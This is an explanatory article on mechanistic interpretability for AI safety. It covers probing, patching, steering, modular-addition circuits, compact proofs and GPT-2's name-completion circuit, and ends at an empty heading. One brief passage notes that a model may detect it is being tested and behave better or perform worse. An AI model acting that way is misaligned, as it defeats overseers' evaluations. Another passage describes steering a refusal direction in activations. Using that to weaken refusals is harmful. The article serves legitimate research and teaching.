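# What the analysis of neural network internals has found, and its limits for AI safety

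## What is inside a neural network and how researchers study it

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, determines its settings. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large neural networks. Structural analysis is the study of a trained network's parts and connections, and of what changes when someone alters them. Most of it is called mechanistic interpretability. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, motivates much of this work. Researchers hope that knowing how a system reaches its answers will help them predict and control it.

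Researchers were already studying the inside of neural networks in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could learn to spread a concept over several units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the inside of an image classifier and found that its early layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to more complex patterns. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks consist of meaningful features joined into understandable circuits, and researchers have since applied that idea to language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the resulting field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

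### Training sets the numbers

Developers choose a network's layout, its training data and the measure of error that training should reduce. The network starts with random weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of it affects another. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the network does its task well, using a procedure that nobody wrote down. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

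Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and researchers can record them at any point, more completely than any neuroscientist can record a living brain. But the numbers have no labels to show what they represent. A researcher may see that a neuron's activation reached 3.1 at the word "France" and still not know whether the neuron responds to countries, capital letters or whatever follows "of".

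### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A good model continues the sentence "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Say there are five here. A table of weights supplies a list of numbers for each token, thousands of numbers long in a large model. These lists are the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each text position that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two stages, a set of attention heads and then a layer of neurons (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

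$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) The plus signs show that each stage adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. The final list above "is" therefore equals the starting list plus the output of every stage, so researchers can ask what each stage contributed.

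An attention head copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In "The capital of France is", the head computes a short list of numbers at "is", called the query, and another list at every position up to that point, called the key. The better a key matches the query, the larger that position's share of attention, and the shares add up to one. Suppose "France" gets 0.8. The head then takes a third list from each position, called the value, mixes the values in proportion to these shares, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". That position now holds information about France, which only attention could have brought there because the neurons work on each position separately.

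Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own incoming weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the original transformer, this function changed negative sums to zero and left positive ones unchanged. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the scaled list back to the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while neuron layers often transform it and retrieve facts. For example, some neurons might respond to the combination of "capital" and "France" and add a pattern that makes "Paris" more likely as the next word.

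After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the list above "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Engineers build heads and neurons into a network, but these may not be the parts that carry meaning. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something a person can name. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a feature is usually a direction in that space. Neurons may respond to unrelated things because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A circuit is a set of connected heads, neurons or features that together carry out one task.

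A well-known circuit of two attention heads continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, the later head locates the position that records a preceding B, which is C, and raises C's score. Barez and colleagues report that the circuit is sufficient for this behaviour in a two-layer model without neurons, and that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

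### From correlation to causation

The simplest way to guess what a part does is to run a lot of text through the network, collect the passages that activate the part most strongly and look for what they share. This takes little effort, but it can easily mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which people interpreted the same directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, in dramatically different ways depending on which dataset the passages came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible explanations too. People are good at finding themes, and a theme in the top passages doesn't show what the part does on all the others.

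A probe tests whether particular information can be read from a network's activations. The researcher labels a set of inputs, for example by whether each sentence is in the past tense, records the activations and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. The result needs a baseline, since a flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything. One remedy is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and count only the accuracy above what that probe achieves.

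Whether the network uses the information is a separate matter, as a small invented network makes plain. It decides whether an apple is too wide for an 80-millimetre slot, and its inputs are the apple's width and its redness on a scale from 0 to 1. One neuron, $a$, copies the width and another, $b$, copies the redness. The output is

$$\text{score} = 1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b - 80,$$

and a positive score means "too wide". An apple 90 millimetres wide with redness 0.9 scores 10. A probe on the two neurons will read the apple's colour perfectly. But set $b$ to zero, or to the value for a green apple, and the score is still 10. Here the zero in the formula gives the answer away. In a network with billions of weights there is seldom such a convenient zero to find.

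Something close to this happens in real trained networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense was still 82.8 per cent accurate on one network trained on these pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was 82.9 per cent accurate on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

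Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word representations instead, in a comparison on the ordinary task, the tense probe's accuracy fell from about 82 to 61 per cent. Their filter for tense was imperfect (it agreed with the probing benchmark's labels 89 per cent of the time), and the networks were simpler than transformers. But in a fully controlled synthetic version of the experiment, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was pure noise with respect to the task.

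To find out what a network uses, someone has to change it. Ablation removes or blanks a component, by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and checks what gets worse. Patching is more selective. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save the activations. Then run it on "The capital of France is", and at one chosen place put in the saved activation from the Italian run. If the model now leans towards "Rome", that place carries information that decides between the two answers. With $M$ for some measure of the output, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the effect of patching component $S$ on input $x$ is

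$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}).$$

If the difference between the scores is 4 in the normal run and −1 after the patch, the effect is 5. Sharkey and colleagues point out that such a patch identifies only the parts responsible for what differs between the two runs. It doesn't reveal what makes the model answer with a city at all, because that is the same for both sentences.

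Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it produces text. To find a direction $v$ for refusal, they often average the activations on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it fulfils. Replacing an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ then makes refusal more or less likely, depending on the sign and size of $\alpha$.

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, but researchers can still easily claim too much from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as the example. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be read from a layer. Successful steering supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested.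 It does not establish that the steered direction is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new way of getting round refusals. A higher rung covers claims about single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues consider these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they think much published work states its findings one rung higher than the evidence supports.

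Interventions can also mislead researchers. Blanking or patching an activation can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, where it may behave unusually. If ablating a part has no effect, the part may still be in use, because another part may hold the same information and take over. Researchers therefore test a whole circuit in two ways. They remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails (necessity), then disable everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency). Both tests give evidence of faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed circuit matches what the network itself computes. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

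### The limits of testing by behaviour

Studying a network's internals is laborious, and developers have an easier method, which is to give the model many inputs and check the outputs. These tests are quick, cover many cases and find real faults. However, two networks can pass the same tests by different computations, so there is reason to examine the internals as well.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clean example, because its networks take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so one picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. The researchers gave a second network an equivalent layout and random starting weights, then trained it in the conventional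 way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer and builds the image from a disorderly patchwork. Changing one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network only smears the image. The team printed a selection of examples but has published the full set.

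Although the tests in this case covered every possible input, the difference matters as soon as somebody changes the network, and developers modify language models constantly. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are also disorderly inside, but they have only hints. For example, GPT-3, an old model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese.

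No one can test a language model on every input. A model that has learned a shortcut may give the same answers on the whole test set as one that has learned the intended rule, then give different answers on other inputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Test questions also leak into training data and inflate scores. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to elicit the ability does not show that the model lacks it. A model may also detect that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better, or perform worse, than it otherwise would. More tests of the same kind may not help much then, but the detection might be visible in the model's activations.

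Researchers have to test whether it does, and whether anyone can find the trace reliably. Barez and colleagues remark that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. This suggests asking in every case how much of the network the researchers explained and what people could do with the explanation.

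## A small network that adds numbers, explained almost completely

Researchers have explained very few trained networks as thoroughly as a small transformer that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. This is called addition modulo 113, and it works like a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network and worked out its procedure from its weights and activations.

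The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads "a b =" and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing. Because there are so few pairs, they could check any claim about the network on all of them.

### Addition by rotation

The network's first table of weights puts each number on a circle. Pick a whole number $k$, the frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The table turns the input $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine these into the coordinates of the angle $w(a+b)$, using two identities from school trigonometry:

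$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output weights contain $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ for every possible answer $c$, so one more round of multiplying and adding gives

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This value peaks at 1 when the angle $w(a+b-c)$ is zero or a whole number of turns. Adding 113 to a number moves its point by $k$ full turns, back to where it was, so the value peaks when $c$ is the remainder of $a+b$ divided by 113, and the network finds it without doing any division.

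Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. The sum is 130, which leaves 17 after subtracting 113. Each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn, so 50 lands 700/113 turns round the circle. That is six full turns and 22/113 of another, or 70.1 degrees, and its coordinates are 0.341 and 0.940. The number 80 lands at 328.1 degrees, with coordinates 0.849 and −0.528. The identities give

$$0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) \approx 0.79, \qquad 0.940 \times 0.849 + 0.341 \times (-0.528) \approx 0.62,$$

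which is a point at 38.2 degrees. The number 17 also lands at 38.2 degrees, so the angle between them is zero and 17 scores 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice. Eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so 25 sits almost on top of 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles. Five frequencies matter in this network, and 25 does badly on two of them:

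| Frequency $k$ | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

(The table counts the five equally, whereas the network weights them somewhat unequally.)

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. To test whether the network depends on them, Nanda and colleagues wrote the scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves and deleted chosen frequencies. Deleting any one of the five greatly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the signal had been adding slightly to the error.

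For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. This is a remarkably good account of a trained network, but the other 79 neurons fit less well, and the formulas describe what the neurons compute without showing how units that only replace negative sums with zero can multiply two numbers.

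### From memorising to generalising

Networks like this one learn in an odd way that researchers call grokking. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to have memorised the answers first and then suddenly learned to add.

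Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through saved stages of training to see how much the network relied on them at each stage. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the frequencies did not affect the loss on the training pairs, which suggests the network was memorising them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies raised this loss more and more as the rotation procedure took over, but accuracy on unseen pairs had not yet improved. It jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded from the weights and stopped interfering.

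The likely cause is weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks all the weights. The rotation procedure solves the task with smaller weights than memorising requires, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

So the abrupt change in behaviour followed a gradual change inside the network, which someone watching the internals could have seen thousands of passes earlier. But they would have needed to know which frequencies to watch, and Nanda and colleagues learned those from the finished network. They say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) provides part of the explanation by tracing the frequencies a network ends up with to its random starting weights.

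### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in another way. They called the rotation procedure the Clock and trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the Clock, which has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, an operation that attention makes easy. They then fixed the attention in a second network so that it always treated both inputs alike, and this network used a different procedure.

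It averages the two points on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line identifies the answer. The neurons can find the direction with absolute values, which are simple to build from units that cut off negative sums. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza, because the regions belonging to the different answers look like slices. The score for answer $c$ is

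$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock formula has only the second factor. The first factor is zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, because the point halfway between them is then the centre of the circle. On a clock face, this happens for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums differ. When Zhong and colleagues left the second network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of pairs right and failed at particular differences between $a$ and $b$, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

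Gradually increasing attention from fixed to normal produced a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others put the numbers on a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. The original explanation seems to be right about the network it describes, but it is a poor guide to other networks, even those trained on the same task.

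McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, think the variety depends partly on how closely one looks. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers that are neighbours on one circle, and combining several circles leaves a single candidate. In the table above, frequency 14 hardly separates 17 from 25, but frequency 35 separates them easily. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern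 in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers. Their theory assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency.

The multiplication step has also become clearer. Zhong and colleagues had run the Pizza's neurons on every input, which showed what the neurons compute but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) concludes that they approximate an integral. Each neuron covers a different angle, and their weighted sum comes close to the smooth function that the procedure needs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result. If a network's weights follow these waves with randomly spread angles, the chance that it adds correctly approaches certainty as the number of neurons grows. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same kind of neuron within a larger task, in a network trained on compound arithmetic, and finds that it matches the theoretical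 wave almost perfectly.

### Three explanations of one kind of network

The Clock and Pizza networks really did work differently. A related line of work is more worrying, because researchers studied the same network design on the same task and disagreed about what it was doing. The task was to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, which the network has to output. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and addition modulo 113 is a simpler example.

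Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices in its neurons and checks the product against every possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to the Clock. As evidence, they recovered the product matrices from the activations, and the scores this procedure predicts explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing the main component from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks with different random starts used different sets of matrices, so they warned against generalising from a single network.

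Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. In their account, a typical neuron does a much simpler test, such as whether the combined rearrangement puts object 1 in position 5. The two inputs push the neuron in opposite directions and cancel out exactly when object 1 lands there. If the neuron fires, it rules out that placement, and 25 such tests identify the order by elimination. More than 99 per cent of neurons fitted the general pattern to some degree. The account also explained the strange finding that the networks became even more accurate when the absolute value replaced the neurons' usual function, so that negative sums counted too. Even so, Stander and colleagues wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability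 research and be confident about one's conclusions".

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. Each matrix rearranges the same small set of vectors, for instance five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has a neuron for each pair of vectors. This accounts for both earlier observations. It also explains why networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left as a puzzle. The first set needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100.

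Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew Stander's explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. So an explanation can pass a series of causal tests and still be wrong about the network, at least when the tests check only a few of its predictions.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.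 Researchers who understand the network should be able to skip most of those inputs.

These networks have one attention head and no neurons. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used the way attention mixes its inputs to show that if a network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. Checking only the simple ones, and assuming the least favourable order, took about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer than checking everything, and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

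A proof that used the whole explanation needed about $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent accuracy, or 34.9 per cent without one mathematical refinement. Some short proofs guaranteed practically nothing. The guarantee was generally better when the explanation matched the network more closely, even among proofs of similar length. Compact proofs can therefore be used to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes.

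Wu and colleagues used this method to compare the explanations of the rearrangement networks. From each explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly, then calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the idealised network's lead for the right answer is larger than that limit, the real network must be right too. Across 100 trained networks, Stander's explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that checking every input takes. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and when they inspected these, many did depart from the explanation. They now claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. A high guaranteed accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation,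 but a low one is harder to interpret, because the proof may have set the limit higher than necessary.

The waste arises because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything unexplained. Suppose that a network scores the right answer 3 points above any other, and that an explanation leaves an error of 0.1 in each of 100 components. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 1, which is too small to change the answer. But without a reason to expect them to cancel, a proof has to allow for all 100 errors pointing the same way. They would then add up to 10, which is more than the 3-point lead, so the proof can't guarantee the answer.

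Gross and colleagues had a worse version of this problem, because errors in a network also multiply. Three of the matrices that determine where the head attends combine into one with a very simple structure, and simplifying that combined matrix does little harm. But when they simplified the three separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. Their networks had only one layer, and errors could build up through the many layers of a large model. They mention the option of giving up strict proof and arguing about what the unexplained parts typically do, which would give a weaker kind of guarantee.

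## The circuit that completes a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned to continue English text of any kind, whereas the networks in the previous section each learned one small task. The model has 124 million weights, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for the parts responsible. In the best-known attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model finishes sentences about two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it adds "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

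One simple way to get the right answer is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John has appeared before, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

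The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. On average, the right name scored 3.56 points higher. The model converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

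### Working back from the answer

Ordinary patching replaces a component's activation, and the change then reaches every later part of the network. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out which heads influence which others. It changes only what one chosen component receives from another. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats, so neither of the first two is the obvious answer. If a patch shrinks the correct name's lead over the other name, the connection carried information about which name to choose.

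The team started at the output and patched the direct connection from each head to the final scores. Three heads in the late layers, called name movers, had a large effect. They attend from the last word to the earlier names, give the right one 0.59 of their attention on average, and copy it. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to, and patching them increased the right name's lead. The team guessed that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

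The team next looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. Attention depends on how well a query matches each key, so they patched the connections into the name movers' queries. Four heads mattered, which the team called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). These heads attend from the last word to the second "John" and pass on information that makes the name movers attend less to John. The information includes both the name and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. When the team patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

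The S-inhibition heads get this information from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", because a previous token head has recorded that "went" follows "John". Both routes indicate that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. There are nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in total.

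### How much the circuit recovers

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its heads working at the words where it uses them and ablated all other head activity. They replaced each ablated activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the share recovered was

$$\frac{\text{circuit's average lead}}{\text{model's average lead}} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%.$$

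With a lead of 3.10, "Mary" is about 22 times as likely as "John". The 87 per cent measures how strongly the circuit favours one name over the other, not the share of sentences it completes correctly or the share of the model's computation that the team explained.

As with the patch from Italy to France, the averages keep whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit doesn't explain why the model outputs a name at all. The neuron layers also kept running throughout the test. The model could still complete the name when the team removed any one of these layers except the first, but not when they removed all the later ones together. The team didn't explain what these layers do.

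A high score does not show that a circuit is complete either. A smaller version without the backup heads (described below) or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two got worse together. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets whose removal left the two leads as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

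### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that write the answer. The lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers, while the others attend to both names equally or mainly to John.

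This compensation is a serious problem for ablation. Someone who started by removing the name movers might have concluded that they hardly matter. A search after the removal would also find a different circuit from the one the intact model uses. Researchers have since seen similar compensation elsewhere, including in a version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, where they named it the Hydra effect.

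Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have a different explanation. They think the compensating parts already work against the main ones in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested the idea by changing the main heads' signal gradually instead of deleting it. At strength $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. They found that a later part's contribution to the right answer often follows a straight line:

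$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a head has $\text{own} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.8$. Normally it contributes −0.5, slightly opposing the right answer. When the main signal is removed, it contributes 0.3. An experimenter who saw only those two contributions would think the head had switched to a backup role, although it followed the same rule throughout.

In the name task, seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, all with a negative $\gamma$. Another head followed one once they also controlled a head through which it received the signal. Ten heads in one model are a small sample, and other smooth curves might fit as well. Still, the account explains why backup heads would exist even if the model had no mechanism for detecting damage.

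### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure. They varied whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, whether to replace activations with an average or with those from another sentence, and whether to intervene at every word or only at some. Depending on these choices, the score of 87 per cent rose above 100 per cent or fell below zero. Ablating connections at specific words best matches what Wang's team had claimed, and it gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

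The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the leads before comparing the circuit with the model, or score each sentence and then average the scores. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's leads are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But its scores on the individual sentences are 50 and 300 per cent, which average 175 per cent. Wang's team averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many sentences.

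There is often no single correct ablation, because the choice partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because its weights come from a known program. One of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, which carries the same positions, but essential when the activation is set to zero, which removes them. For GPT-2, they recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and with averages if only the choice between two names is of interest.

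### The circuit on new prompts

If the model works by finding a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives her the milk, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead did not make the model less accurate. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, although the team admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. It does not explain why the model still preferred the right name in most cases.

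Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on its own on prompts like these. The simple procedure should fail on them, but the circuit did better than the full model. The circuit's lead for the correct name was 129 per cent of the model's when Mary's name appeared twice and 259 per cent when it appeared three times.

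They traced this to the test. Isolating the circuit means ablating every path outside it, and the only path left into the duplicate token heads comes from the second "John". The isolated circuit can therefore detect that John is repeated but not that Mary is, which biases it towards the right answer in a way that doesn't affect the intact model. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original heads again, with 92 and 85 per cent of the connections in common. So the list of heads seems fairly reliable, but the three-step procedure is too simple an account of what the heads do.

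Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, got a less favourable result with a wider range of changes to the prompts, such as adding a third person or replacing the names with single letters. They used an automatic method to find a circuit for each version, then tested it on the others. In six of the seven pairs of versions they compared for GPT-2 small, one version's circuit worked on the other's prompts but not the reverse. In the seventh, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, so two circuits can evidently share many parts and still not be interchangeable.

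Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Circuits found on either task alone did badly on the other. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. It contained parts of both separate circuits, so a good score on a set of prompts does not show that the model handles them all the same way.

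### Many circuits for one behaviour

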